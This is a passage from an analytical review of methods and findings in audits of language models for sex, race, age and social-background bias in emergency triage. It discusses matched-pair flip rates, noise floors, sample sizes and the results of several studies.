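The two standards give different results for each rule. To apply counterfactual fairness, an auditor would need to know how group membership affects what patients report, and there is no agreed model of that for triage.

The full definition can also count correct triage as unfair. If poverty and pollution have made someone's asthma worse, and race affected where that person lives, then in the counterfactual world the patient is less ill and gets a less urgent level. Kusner and colleagues allow for variants that permit some effects of group membership, but somebody has to choose which ones. For triage, the effects on how ill a patient is surely have to be among them. Guerra-Adames and colleagues describe their own test more modestly, as a sensitivity analysis and not an estimate of causal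 effects.

### Whether race can be swapped

In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann (2019) objects to the idea of changing race and nothing else. She argues that race is a system of social relations and meanings, built up through slavery, segregation and unequal schools, so it can't be changed on its own. An employer may read the same high school diploma differently for a Black and a White applicant, because segregation made schools unequal. If the Black applicant's diploma comes from a mostly White school, the employer may make other assumptions. She concludes that there is no neutral way to make the two applicants identical except for race.

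Kohler-Hausmann still thinks audit studies are valuable. On this view, they reveal discrimination because most people already believe applicants who present themselves the same way deserve the same answer, which is a moral judgment the experiment can't supply.

The usual reply comes from Greiner and Rubin's *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (2011), which proposes studying how people respond to a perceived trait instead of the trait itself. The experiment intervenes on the decision-maker at the moment they learn the applicant's race, so nobody has to imagine the same applicant with a different race. Kohler-Hausmann answers that the decision-maker must still see two candidates as the same person with different skin colours, even though race shapes how people interpret everything else about a candidate. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) also challenge treating the effect of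 perceived race as the effect of race.

Changing the stated race in a triage note is a better test of a language model than of a clinician, because the auditor controls exactly what text the model receives. If replacing "White" with "Black" reliably changes the triage level, the word caused the change, whatever race itself is. For example, the model may have given less weight to a pain score of "7 out of 10" when "Black" came before it. The test doesn't need to separate the effect of the word's own meaning from its effect on how the model interprets the rest of the note, because either could delay a patient's care.

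If a model passes a test that changes only the demographic label, we learn just that it ignores the label. Real Black patients' notes may also differ in the clinic named, the insurance listed and the nurse's wording. Gaebler and colleagues point out that a system that deleted every name before scoring would pass a test that changes only names, but could still treat groups differently through such details. Which of these details an audit should hold fixed depends partly on what fairness requires.

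### When age or sex should change the level

A difference in triage level between matched versions of a case is evidence of bias only if the detail that was changed should not affect triage. Age often should affect it. For example, a heart rate of 130 can be normal in a baby but is worrying in an adult, and the ESI sets separate limits for children. An auditor testing race or sex should therefore keep the age in every version. Testing age itself requires clinicians to decide in advance which level each version should get, because the correct levels may differ.

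Differences by sex are harder to interpret. Guerra-Adames and colleagues consider the objection that men arriving at emergency departments may be more seriously ill on average. They reply that this can't explain a difference within a matched pair, because both versions of the note contain the same clinical facts. They are right about the patients, but a model could also treat "male" as evidence about something the note leaves out. In the Western Australian chest-pain study, for example, the risk of a serious outcome was about 9% for men and 4% for women. A model that rated the man as more urgent on identical notes might be using that difference in risk, and the matched test can't distinguish this from prejudice.

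Whether such a difference should affect the triage level depends on the risk threshold. If a 2% risk is enough for level 2, both patients belong there, even though the man's risk is higher. With a 6% threshold, they would be assigned different levels. The ESI places chest pain that might be a heart attack at level 2 for either sex, so a model that moved only the woman down to level 3 would violate the rule even if its risk estimates were accurate.

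Aljohani and colleagues sort the other details in a similar way. Race, language, insurance, income and housing shouldn't change the level unless they affect how ill the patient is or how much history is available. Advance notice from an ambulance crew, a recent hospital stay or danger at home sometimes should, so they left these out of their overall measure of bias. Language is a borderline case. The phrase about needing an interpreter led the original Qwen model to assign a more urgent level in 17% of cases, and the phrase about speaking English did so in 5%. Under their instructions, that was an error, but a nurse who can't get a clear history might reasonably do the same.

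Auditors should settle these questions with clinicians for each complaint before seeing any results, and write down which details may change the triage level and in which direction. Otherwise, they could too easily let their preferences about the results determine whether they call a difference bias or good medicine.

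## Measuring a difference and separating it from noise

Once an auditor has matched versions of each case and clinicians have agreed which details shouldn't affect triage, the auditor can count how often the model's answers differ. Most audits report the flip rate, the share of matched pairs in which the model assigns the two versions different triage levels. But the flip rate doesn't show which group is disadvantaged, and language models often give different answers to identical text. An audit that ignores these problems can mistake random variation for bias, or miss a consistent bias against one group because the flip rate is no higher than random variation would produce.

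### Counting flips and their direction

Take pairs that differ only in the patient's sex. Let $a$ be the share of all pairs in which the woman gets the less urgent level, and $b$ the share in which the man does. The flip rate $F$, directional ratio $r$ and net shift $D$ are then

$$F = a + b \qquad r = \frac{a}{b} \qquad D = a - b$$

The net shift follows from the other two. Since $a = rb$, the flip rate is $b(r+1)$ and the net shift is $b(r-1)$, so

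$$D = F \times \frac{r-1}{r+1}$$

In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews found a flip rate of 12.0% and a directional ratio of 2.15 for DeepSeek-V3.1. The net shift is therefore 12.0 × 1.15/3.15, or about 4.4 percentage points. In every 1,000 pairs, the woman got the less urgent level about 82 times and the man about 38 times.

The ratio and the net shift can rank two results in opposite orders. When Guerra-Adames and colleagues changed the patient's sex for models trained to imitate past triage decisions, 8.4% of the Bordeaux pairs flipped, with a net shift of 1.1 points against women. In the Boston data, 28.2% flipped, with a net shift of 2.2 points. The formula gives a higher ratio for Bordeaux (about 1.3) than for Boston (about 1.2), but the net shift is twice as large in Boston. The net shift better indicates how many people a lean affects. However, it treats a move between levels 4 and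 5 the same as one between 2 and 3, so auditors should also separately count moves across the line between 2 and 3.

### Comparing groups instead of pairs

Young and Matthews also define three measures that compare women and men as groups. The demographic parity difference is the gap in how often the model rates each group as urgent, meaning level 1 or 2:

$$\text{DPD} = \left|P(\text{level} \le 2 \mid \text{woman}) - P(\text{level} \le 2 \mid \text{man})\right|$$

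The equalised odds gap uses the nurse's level as the reference standard. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of patients the nurse rated urgent whom the model also rates urgent. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of patients the nurse did not rate urgent whom the model rates urgent.

$$\text{EO gap} = \max\left(|\text{TPR}_F - \text{TPR}_M|,\ |\text{FPR}_F - \text{FPR}_M|\right)$$

The calibration gap uses what happened later. At each level $k$, it compares the shares of women and men whom the hospital admitted, and it takes the largest difference:

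$$\text{Cal gap} = \max_k \left|P(\text{admitted} \mid \text{level}=k, \text{woman}) - P(\text{admitted} \mid \text{level}=k, \text{man})\right|$$

Suppose an auditor has 200 cases, each in a female and a male version, and the nurse rated 100 of them urgent. The model rates 84 of those 100 urgent in the female version and 90 in the male version. Among the other 100, it rates 19 urgent in the female version and 20 in the male version. The demographic parity difference is 3.5 points (103 against 110 out of 200). The equalised odds gap is 6 points, the larger of the differences in the two sets of cases. If the nurse was right, the 6-point difference among urgent cases reflects missed emergencies, and the 1-point difference among the rest reflects uneven upgrades. A report that gives only the larger difference doesn't show which kind of error produced it.

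In a fully matched set like this one, the demographic parity difference is the size of the net shift across the line between levels 2 and 3, regardless of direction. DeepSeek's difference was 2.4 points. Young and Matthews had set the acceptable limit at 5 points, so the model passed even though it disadvantaged women twice as often as men.

### Testing five models on the same text

For the main study, Young and Matthews drew 9,368 cases from the Boston records. The cases were spread across triage levels and eight kinds of complaint, and 9,346 of them were given an opposite-sex version. Each new first name came from a pool for the patient's race, so that changing the sex wouldn't also suggest a different race. Young and Matthews ran every original and opposite-sex version through five models from five companies, using four prompts: a plain instruction, a request for step-by-step reasoning,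 an instruction to ignore demographics, and a blinded version. This produced 374,275 answers.

Young and Matthews set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero. In principle, that makes answers repeatable. They also decided in advance to attribute flip rates below 5% to chance. All five models exceeded 5% under the plain instruction, so Young and Matthews concluded that all five respond to gender more than chance would explain. To check the threshold, they ran 500 cases twice through Gemini-3-Flash, and only 2 of the 499 usable pairs (0.4%) differed. They didn't repeat this check on the other four models.

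Young and Matthews's blinded condition can replace the missing checks. Blinding deletes the line with the patient's name, age and sex and changes any remaining "he" or "she" to "they". In their printed example, Keisha and DeShawn are both 59 and have the same abdominal pain and vital signs, so their blinded cases are identical. If a model assigns them different triage levels, it has given different answers to the same input, so the blinded flip rate is a noise floor. Young and Matthews treat blinding as a possible remedy for bias and don't draw this conclusion, which is an interpretation of their published table. The net shifts below come from the formula above.

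| Model | Flip rate, name and sex changed | Flip rate, blinded (same text) | Directional ratio, name and sex changed (range) | Net shift against women, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 (1.19–1.52) | 1.7 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 (0.98–1.27) | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 (1.90–2.44) | 4.4 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 (0.82–1.03) | −0.5 |
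| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 (0.87–0.98) | −1.8 |

The directional ratios under blinding support this reading. A model can't favour one of two identical texts, so the ratio should be close to 1. The five blinded ratios run from 0.93 to 1.22, and the range around each includes 1.

The floors are not exact, because blinding also removes the patient's age. A model's answers may be less consistent without the age, and the blinded rate would then overstate the noise in the full cases. This probably happened with Nemotron-3-Super, whose answers to the same blinded text differed more often than its answers across the changed pairs. Its blinded rate of 63.5% is close to the 67% expected from picking one of three levels at random.

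It is unclear why a model would be so erratic at temperature zero. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) also found that a model on a provider's servers gave inconsistent answers at that setting, but in only 2.3% of comparisons. The usual explanation is that providers process requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch can cause tiny rounding differences. This effect seems too small to explain Nemotron's result. The provider may not have applied the temperature setting.

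### Which claims survive

The claim about Gemini-3-Flash is the best supported. The model almost never changes its answer when given the same text again, but it flips in 11.7% of pairs when the name and sex change, and those flips disadvantage women more often than men. GPT-4.1-Nano also reacts to the change, flipping about twice as often as its noise floor, but it doesn't consistently disadvantage either sex. The claim about Mistral-Small-3.2 is unsupported, because its flip rate is no higher than its noise floor and its ratio could easily be 1.

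DeepSeek's result looks contradictory at first. Its flip rate is indistinguishable from noise, yet its flips go against women more than twice as often as against men. Bellibatlu and colleagues show why both can be true. Suppose a model must decide whether a patient is urgent, and across repeated runs it says yes to the man with probability $p_M$ and to the woman with probability $p_F$. If the auditor runs each version once, the expected flip rate is

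$$F = \frac{f_M + f_F}{2} + (p_M - p_F)^2$$

where $f_M = 2p_M(1-p_M)$ is the noise floor for the man's version and $f_F$ is the floor for the woman's. A lean adds only its square. The net shift, by contrast, is

$$D = p_M(1-p_F) - p_F(1-p_M) = p_M - p_F$$

which is the lean itself, with no noise in it. If the model rates the man urgent on 60% of runs and the woman on 50%, the average floor is 49% and the flip rate is 50%. An auditor who compared only those two numbers would see almost nothing, although the woman's chance of an urgent level is ten points lower.

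Squaring a lean of 4.4 percentage points (0.044) gives about 0.2 of a percentage point. DeepSeek's flip rate was 0.1 of a point above its floor, roughly what the equation predicts. The match is only approximate because there are five levels rather than two, and because a lean concentrated in a few kinds of case would raise the flip rate more than one spread evenly.

The claim about DeepSeek therefore depends on the direction of the flips, which auditors can test with McNemar's test. If sex makes no difference, each flip is equally likely to go either way. With about 1,120 flips, we would expect roughly 560 against each sex, and the count would rarely differ from that by more than 35. DeepSeek had about 765 flips against women and 355 against men, a gap too large for noise to plausibly explain.

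For Nemotron-3-Super, about 2,130 flips went against men and 1,960 against women, a women-to-men ratio of 0.92. Chance would produce a gap this wide less than 1% of the time, which is suggestive, but the evidence is weaker after allowing for the five models tested. The model showed a similar lean when it reasoned step by step, with a ratio of 0.90. If the gap is real, it is no smaller than Gemini's (1.8 points compared with 1.7), although the 0.92 ratio makes it look trivial.

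Two of the five models lean clearly against women, one may lean slightly against men, one responds to the change but in no clear direction, and one shows no effect beyond noise. This is a narrower result than all five exceeding chance, and the strongest finding comes from a model in which comparing flip rates alone would have found no problem.

A noise floor measured on one model can't be used for another. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran 16 invented cases through six models, ten times for most of them, and scored six yes-or-no decisions. The models' noise floors ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and neither size nor vendor predicted them. Within their main model, the floor was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care but 17.9% for urging caution about controlled drugs, a decision for which the prompt gave no criteria.

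Setting the temperature to zero removed all the noise for three of the four models run locally. But if the hospital's system runs at a higher temperature, an audit at zero doesn't test the system as the hospital uses it. A model that at the higher temperature rates one version of a case urgent 51% of the time and the other 49% would rate them differently every time at zero.

Young and Matthews have since adopted a stricter design in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026). They now argue that auditors must measure the noise floor before calling a difference bias. They also run both versions of a case with the same seed, a number that fixes the model's random choices, to keep chance from affecting one version more than the other.

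### A change of provider

*EQUITRIAGE* reports that changing only the gender word flipped 19.2% of pairs for Gemini-3-Flash, and changing only the name, to another of the same sex and race, flipped 18.5%. Yet changing both name and gender flipped just 11.7%. Young and Matthews suggest that the model's answer is steadier when the name and gender match, but the pattern may come from the servers rather than the model.

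However, they ran the main study of this model through Ollama Cloud and these extra tests through OpenRouter, then compared the new answers with the levels for the original cases. If those levels came from the main study, each comparison uses answers from two providers, which may run the model differently.

Several details fit this explanation. A quite different edit, removing the name and gender but keeping the age, gave nearly the same flip rate, 18.0%. Two runs on OpenRouter disagreed only 0.4% of the time, so ordinary noise there can't be the cause. And DeepSeek, which ran on one provider throughout, flipped in 9.9% to 12.9% of pairs under the same three edits, close to its floor. Still, nobody has tested this inference. Young and Matthews could probably do so without running the model again, by comparing OpenRouter's answers for the 500 cases they ran twice with Ollama Cloud's answers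 for the same cases.

A change of provider wouldn't necessarily overturn the finding that the gender word alone produces no lean in Gemini-3-Flash. Extra flips that go equally in both directions pull the ratio between the two directions toward 1 but don't change the net shift. With 19.2% of pairs flipping, a lean of 1.7 points would still give a ratio of about 1.2. The measured ratio was 1.00 across about 1,800 flips, and chance would rarely move it from 1.2 to 1.00.

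### Harmless edits as a stricter baseline

Running a model repeatedly on the same text measures how consistent its answers are, but not how they change after edits that shouldn't matter. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's sex in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 gave a different answer on 14.9% of them. When they left the sex unchanged and reworded one sentence instead, it gave a different answer on 14.1%. Most of the apparent effect of changing the patient's sex could therefore have come from editing the text at all.

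In a second test, they changed the patient's sex or the writing style in 100 cases and compared the effects on two Llama models with both baselines. The effect exceeded the models' own noise in 14 of 24 comparisons, but it also exceeded the effect of rewording in only 2 of those 14. They matched the amount of text changed, which matters because the flip rate for one question rose from 6% to 14% as the reworded share of the text went from 5% to 60%.

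Rewording is also an imperfect baseline. It can slightly change the clinical meaning, which makes the noise floor too high, and 100 cases are too few to detect a small lean. Even a flip rate above the noise floor doesn't establish that GPT-4.1-Nano reacts to sex in particular, since it might react the same way to any new name. The finding for DeepSeek-V3.1 is better supported because Young and Matthews also tested that model by swapping the name for another of the same sex and race. This gave a ratio of 1.02, so a new name alone doesn't produce the model's lean against women.

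### Positive controls and unstable models

Positive controls identify a model that scores well only because it ignores added text. Aljohani and colleagues added new confusion and several other clinical findings that should make a child's case more urgent. The table gives the share of 352 cases that each model moved to a more urgent level.

| Added finding | Original Qwen2.5-7B | Version trained on triage cases |
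|---|---|---|
| Blue skin, needs help breathing at once | 94.6% | 100% |
| Having a seizure on arrival | 85.8% | 100% |
| Severe breathing difficulty, oxygen saturation 88% | 85.8% | 92.6% |
| Severe pain, 10 out of 10, inconsolable | 63.9% | 89.8% |
| Likely to need blood tests, imaging, fluids and drugs | 35.8% | 39.5% |

Across all the demographic and background phrases tested, the original model changed its level in 16.0% of cases and the trained version in 5.3%. The trained version responded less to those phrases but more to illness. The low figures in the last row are mostly expected, since extra tests shouldn't move a child who is already at level 3. But the trained version also moved 5.1% of cases to a less urgent level when extra tests were added, which makes no sense under the ESI.

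These controls count any move in the right direction as a pass. A model that shifted a child having a seizure from level 4 to level 3 would pass, although the child would still be dangerously undertriaged. A better control would specify beforehand which level each altered case should reach and count how many reach it.

Aljohani and colleagues also ran the unaltered cases five times before testing for bias. Seven of the ten models gave the same answers every time. One, MedGemma-4B-PT, gave the same level on all five runs in only 3.7% of cases, and any two of its runs agreed just 27.6% of the time. The researchers excluded it from the bias analysis because they couldn't have distinguished the effect of the added phrase from noise. On blinded text, Nemotron-3-Super's repeated runs agreed only 36.5% of the time, so a similar rule might well have excluded it from *EQUITRIAGE*. Excluding such a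 model from a bias estimate is sensible, but the audit should still report the instability, since a hospital shouldn't use a triage model whose answer to the same case changes from run to run.

Even if a model gives the same answer every time a case is rerun, an added phrase can change that answer for reasons unrelated to what the phrase says. GPT-OSS-120B gave identical answers on repeated runs, yet adding phrases changed its triage level in 40.8% of cases. Without a neutral phrase of similar length for comparison, it is hard to tell how many of those changes were responses to the content.

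### Calibrated by sex, inconsistent within pairs

DeepSeek-V3.1 had a calibration gap of only 1.3 points, even though its recommendations tended to disfavor women. This can easily happen. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 men and 1,000 equally ill women, the model puts half the men at level 2 and half at level 3. It treats the women the same way, except that it moves 40 borderline women from level 2 to level 3, and the hospital later admits 18 of those 40.

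| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at level 2 | 500 | 460 |
| Admitted from level 2 | 275 (55.0%) | 257 (55.9%) |
| Patients at level 3 | 500 | 540 |
| Admitted from level 3 | 175 (35.0%) | 193 (35.7%) |

A small calibration gap is weak evidence that a model treats matched patients alike. Here the net shift is 4 points, but the calibration gap is 0.9, well within the 3 points that Young and Matthews set as acceptable. The women who moved between levels were neither very ill nor very well, so moving them hardly changed the average at either level.

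Sometimes a model can't pass both the matched-pair test and the comparison of admission rates. Suppose that, among patients with identical notes, men are more often seriously ill than women, because sex provides information about illness that the notes leave out. A model that gives both the same triage level passes the matched-pair test, but the men at that level will be sicker on average. Rating the women as less urgent could bring the admission rates closer together, but the model would then fail the matched-pair test.

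Young and Matthews compare their result to a theorem that the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved in 2017. It concerns groups in which the outcome is not equally common. In that situation, a prediction that means the same thing for both groups can't also have the same error rates for both, except in degenerate cases such as perfect prediction. The reason is arithmetic. If $p$ is the share of a group that is critically ill, and $v$ is the share of those rated urgent who are critically ill, then

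$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-v}{v} \times \text{TPR}$$

Suppose 40% of men and 20% of women are critically ill. In each group, a model detects 80% of the critically ill, and half of the patients it rates urgent are critically ill. The formula then gives a false positive rate of 53% for men and 20% for women. If the false positive rates were equal, either the detection rate or the share of urgent ratings that are correct would have to differ between men and women.

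The theorem is about groups and doesn't cover changing the sex listed in one patient's record, as Young and Matthews acknowledge. It also doesn't make DeepSeek's lean unavoidable. In a matched set, each record appears once as a woman's and once as a man's, so illness is equally common in both groups and the conflict the theorem describes doesn't arise.

### How many pairs an audit needs

To plan a paired test, give each pair a score of +1 if the woman gets the less urgent level, −1 if the man does and 0 if the levels match. The average score is the net shift $D$. When $D$ is small, the variance of the scores is close to the flip rate $F$. An auditor who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real shift needs about

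$$n \approx (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{F}{D^2} \approx 7.85 \times \frac{F}{D^2}$$

pairs, with $F$ and $D$ written as proportions. For DeepSeek's figures, this is 7.85 × 0.12/0.044², or about 490 pairs. A lean like Gemini's needs about 3,200, and one like Nemotron's about 10,600, more than *EQUITRIAGE* had.

| Net shift to detect | Flip rate 5% | Flip rate 12% | Flip rate 44% |
|---|---|---|---|
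| 4 points | 250 pairs | 590 pairs | 2,200 pairs |
| 2 points | 980 pairs | 2,400 pairs | 8,600 pairs |
| 1 point | 3,900 pairs | 9,400 pairs | 35,000 pairs |

Noise means an audit needs more data, because it raises the flip rate without raising the net shift. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that taking the majority answer from five runs removed 39% of their main model's noise, but an audit that does this tests a majority-vote system, which the hospital may not use. Running the same few cases many times also doesn't show how the system would triage patients unlike those in the cases.

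An auditor has to estimate the flip rate from a pilot, and a small pilot can give a poor estimate. Bellibatlu and colleagues planned for at least 25 flips. To reach that number with their main model's floor, they would have needed 184 cases based on a four-case pilot, but 289 based on the sixteen-case study. They describe 25 as illustrative, and it is a low target, because by the formula above 25 flips are enough to reliably detect a directional ratio of about 3.5 but not one of 2.

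An auditor who makes ten comparisons and wants to keep the overall risk of a false alarm near 5% needs about 70% more pairs for each one than a single comparison would need. Each subgroup also needs a full sample of its own. At a flip rate of 12%, detecting a 4-point shift separately in each of eight kinds of complaint would take about 4,700 pairs in total, before adjusting for the eight comparisons.

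## What audits of general-purpose models have found

A model's bias may match or reverse that of clinicians, depending on which patient characteristic an auditor changes. Young and Matthews found that two of the five models they tested were biased against women, as were nurses in the same hospital's records. Several models have tended to rate a case as more urgent when the patient is described as Black, the reverse of the usual human pattern. Signs of poverty or homelessness also tend to raise the assigned urgency, while some stigmatising details, such as a record of frequent visits, lower it.

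Nearly all of this evidence comes from models that are small, cheap or free to download. In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) ran Qwen3-32B, Mistral Small 3.1, MedGemma 27B, Phi-4 and Llama 3.3 70B on their own machines, in line with the data agreement for the Boston records. The study appeared in October 2026, but the models date from 2024 and 2025. Young and Matthews's audit includes some more recent models, though Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek have released newer generations since. None of the triage-level audits below covers today's flagship models, whose biases could be smaller, larger or in a different direction.

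### Sex

Across all complaints, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the woman the less urgent level about twice as often as the man. For chest pain it did so nine times as often, with 91 flips against the woman and 10 against the man. Because so few flips went against the man, the underlying ratio could be anywhere from about 5 to 17, but even 5 is far above the model's overall ratio of about 2. Gemini-3-Flash's disparity is also concentrated in chest pain.

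| Directional ratio (above 1 disadvantages women) | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Gemini-3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | 9.10 | 4.83 |
| Abdominal pain | 2.41 | 1.76 |
| Psychiatric | 1.45 | 1.20 |
| All complaints | 2.15 | 1.34 |

Young and Matthews had predicted that chest pain and psychiatric complaints would show the largest disparities, but they were right only about chest pain. DeepSeek's second-highest ratio was for neurological complaints (3.88).

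The chest-pain result looks less extreme when measured by net shift. Chest pain was one of eight kinds of complaint sampled roughly evenly, so about 1,170 of the 9,346 pairs should involve it. On that assumption, DeepSeek's net shift for chest pain was about 7 points against women, compared with 4.4 points overall. The ratio for chest pain is four times the overall ratio, but the net shift is less than twice the overall shift, partly because a smaller share of chest-pain pairs flipped.

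Nurses in the Boston records also rated men as urgent more often than women, and by a similar amount. If they rated 40 of every 100 women as urgent, the odds ratio of 1.16 means they would have rated nearly 44 of every 100 men as urgent. This similarity doesn't establish that DeepSeek learned the disparity from nurses' decisions. In the Western Australian study, men with chest pain had about twice the risk of a serious outcome that women did, and a model could have learned that difference from medical text. The concentration of the disparity in chest pain cases is consistent with either explanation.

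The other three models do not show this pattern. Wang and colleagues found no sex disparity in Qwen3's independent answers to 118 cases, but that is probably too few cases to detect a disparity the size of Gemini's.

Young and Matthews also divided their pairs by the patient's race. DeepSeek's ratio was 2.79 for Hispanic patients, 2.47 for Asian patients, 2.14 for White patients and 1.92 for Black patients. They use these figures to argue against reporting only averages. The argument is sound, but the figures support it only weakly. If Hispanic patients made up the same share of the sample as of the hospital's patients, they contributed only about 100 flips. The plausible range for their ratio would then be about 1.8 to 4.3, which includes the figures for all the other groups.

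### Sex and age

The tendency to give women a less urgent level than men grows with age in two models, while DeepSeek's is largest in middle age. The table converts Young and Matthews's flip rates and ratios into net shifts. A negative number means the man got the less urgent level more often.

| Net shift against women, in points | Age 18–44 | Age 45–64 | Age 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.6 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
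| GPT-4.1-Nano | −1.1 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4.1 | 5.8 | 3.3 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | −1.3 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | −3.4 | 1.0 | −2.5 |

GPT-4.1-Nano's overall ratio was 1.11, close to parity, because the model favored younger women and disfavored older women, and the two effects partly cancelled out. An audit that reported only the overall ratio would miss both effects.

Young and Matthews describe the age pattern as the opposite of the one in heart attack care. They cite a 1999 study by Vaccarino and colleagues in which women under 50 hospitalized with a heart attack died there more than twice as often as men of the same age. That gap narrowed with age and was no longer significant after 74. The comparison is loose because Vaccarino and colleagues counted deaths after a diagnosis of one disease, while the audit covers triage levels before any diagnosis, across many complaints.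 The gap in deaths might exist even if nurses triaged every young woman correctly.

Young and Matthews suggest that the pattern arises because models connect an older woman's symptoms with harmless causes such as muscle pain or anxiety. The risk of ectopic pregnancy could also explain part of it, since it gives a model a medical reason to rate a young woman with abdominal pain as more urgent than a man, and that reason disappears with age. Consistent with this, four of the five models tended to rate women as more urgent than men in the youngest group, although most of those differences are small enough to be chance. Nobody has tested either explanation. A first test would be to divide the abdominal-pain pairs by age, because if the pregnancy explanation is right, the tendency to rate young women as more urgent should be strongest in those pairs.

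### Race

Wang and colleagues took 120 real cases from the Boston records and made two versions of each that differed only in the patient's race, so that "a 47-year-old male" in the opening phrase became a Black or a White 47-year-old male. They mainly studied teams of models that discuss a case, but each model first answered alone. They collected five separate answers for each version and took the median, and they repeated this 12 times per case, which gave 1,440 comparisons per model.

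| Model answering alone | Flips giving the Black version the more urgent level | Flips giving the White version the more urgent level | Net shift toward the Black version, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 127 | 26 | 7.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99 | 11 | 6.1 |
| MedGemma 27B | 93 | 24 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 80 | 25 | 3.8 |
| Phi-4 | 63 | 26 | 2.6 |

One flip involved a 47-year-old man with a history of sudden cardiac arrest who had a fever two days after a procedure. Qwen3 assigned the White version level 3 in all five answers and the Black version level 2 in three of five, so the median answers differed by one level.

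All five models rated the Black version as more urgent on average, and the result barely changed when Wang and colleagues repeated the test. The Black version's average level was more urgent in 59 of 60 runs and tied in the other. Every run used the same 120 cases, however, and with 12 comparisons per case, Llama's 99 flips toward the Black version could come from as few as nine patients. The repeated runs make random variation in the models' answers an unlikely explanation, but they don't show whether another 120 patients would produce differences of the same size.

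The difference was small. On average, the models rated the Black version 0.03 to 0.06 of a level more urgent, depending on the model. Nurses in the veterans' hospitals rated Black patients 0.03 to 0.08 of a level less urgent than White patients, so the models' difference is about as large as the nurses' in that study but in the opposite direction. The filmed-actor experiment is a closer comparison because it also held the illness constant. In that experiment, nurses undertriaged Black and Hispanic patients somewhat more often than White patients.

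If models rate Black patients as more urgent than White patients, they could be giving Black patients too much urgency or White patients too little. Wang and colleagues compared the models' independent answers with the nurse's level in 60 of the cases. The answers were less urgent than the nurse's in 36% to 59% of cases and more urgent in 5% to 28%. If the nurses were right, many of the flips probably left the White version undertriaged. Wang and colleagues also found decisions where only the Black version was rated above the nurse's level, so both kinds of error seem to occur.

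An earlier study found a shift in the same direction, but with weaker statistics. In 2024, Omar and colleagues asked nine models whether the patient in each of 500 invented emergency cases was urgent or non-urgent. They compared versions of the cases that stated one of 23 identities with a version that stated none. Llama 3.1 70B scored Black patients 0.050 higher for urgency than patients with no stated identity, which appears to mean that it called them urgent about five percentage points more often. That is close to the net shift for Llama 3.3 in the later study, although that study compared Black patients with White patients.

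Only two of the nine models showed any significant difference on the triage question. Testing 23 identities in nine models means more than 200 comparisons, and about ten could reach significance by chance. The tests Omar and colleagues used should produce fewer false positives than that, because they did not account for every identity appearing on the same cases. Still, Llama's p-value of 0.035 is weak evidence. With all nine models pooled, Black, Native American, homeless and transgender patients were each between 1.5 and 1.8 percentage points more likely to be rated urgent.

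Omar and colleagues published a larger version in *Nature Medicine* in 2025 that tested nine models on 1,000 cases, half of them real. According to Wang and colleagues, it found that the models recommended more urgent or more invasive care for marginalised patients.

*Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2025) compared the average triage level that seven older models gave to each combination of sex and race. It states that White men were the least preferred group in every model, but its averages don't support this for all seven. A general preference against White men would also be hard to reconcile with Young and Matthews's audit, in which DeepSeek leaned against White women. It seems safer to conclude that preferences for particular combinations exist and differ between models.

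### Income, housing and language

Evidence on social background comes mainly from Aljohani and colleagues, who added phrases about it to 352 children's cases. The table compares the original Qwen2.5-7B's answers with and without these phrases. The net shift here is the share of cases the model rated less urgent with a phrase added minus the share it rated more urgent.

| Detail added | Less urgent | More urgent | Net shift toward less urgent, in points |
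|---|---|---|---|
| Stable housing | 18.2% | 0.6% | 17.6 |
| Unstable housing or homeless | 2.6% | 15.6% | −13.1 |
| High-income neighbourhood | 14.5% | 1.7% | 12.8 |
| Low-income area | 3.1% | 8.5% | −5.4 |
| Commercial insurance | 18.5% | 1.4% | 17.0 |
| No insurance | 14.5% | 5.1% | 9.4 |
| Speaks English | 14.2% | 4.8% | 9.4 |
| Needs an interpreter | 8.8% | 17.0% | −8.2 |
| White | 8.8% | 7.1% | 1.7 |
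| Non-Hispanic Black | 10.5% | 8.5% | 2.0 |

The gap between the two housing phrases is about 31 points, far larger than any racial or sex difference in the other audits. This may overstate the net shift between a housed and a homeless patient, because a case that one phrase moved down and the other moved up counts twice. The net shift is between about 15 and 31 points, which is still very large for a model instructed to ignore housing.

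In each of these comparisons of housing, income, insurance and language, the model rated the less advantaged child as more urgent. For language, this is the reverse of the pattern among nurses, who were more likely to undertriage children from Spanish-speaking families. The model seems to respond to how reassuring each detail sounds. It rated cases that mentioned stable housing, private insurance or a wealthy neighbourhood as less urgent than cases that gave no such detail. Part of the gap therefore comes from the model lowering the urgency of advantaged children, which is undertriage if it places them below the correct level.

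The two race labels had nearly the same effect. Each moved slightly more cases down than up, and their net effects were one case apart out of 352. This doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues' finding, because the patients here were children, the model was much smaller, and the instructions told it to ignore race. But it shows that a model can respond strongly to poverty without favouring either of these race labels.

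Larger models were no more consistent than smaller ones. Demographic phrases changed the triage level in 19% of cases for Qwen2.5-7B, 23% for Qwen2.5-14B, and 53% for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. MedGemma-27B-IT, which has medical training, changed its level in 40% of cases, and most of those changes assigned the child a less urgent level. These figures combine all the language and race phrases, so they measure how often a model's recommendation changes, but not which groups are disadvantaged.

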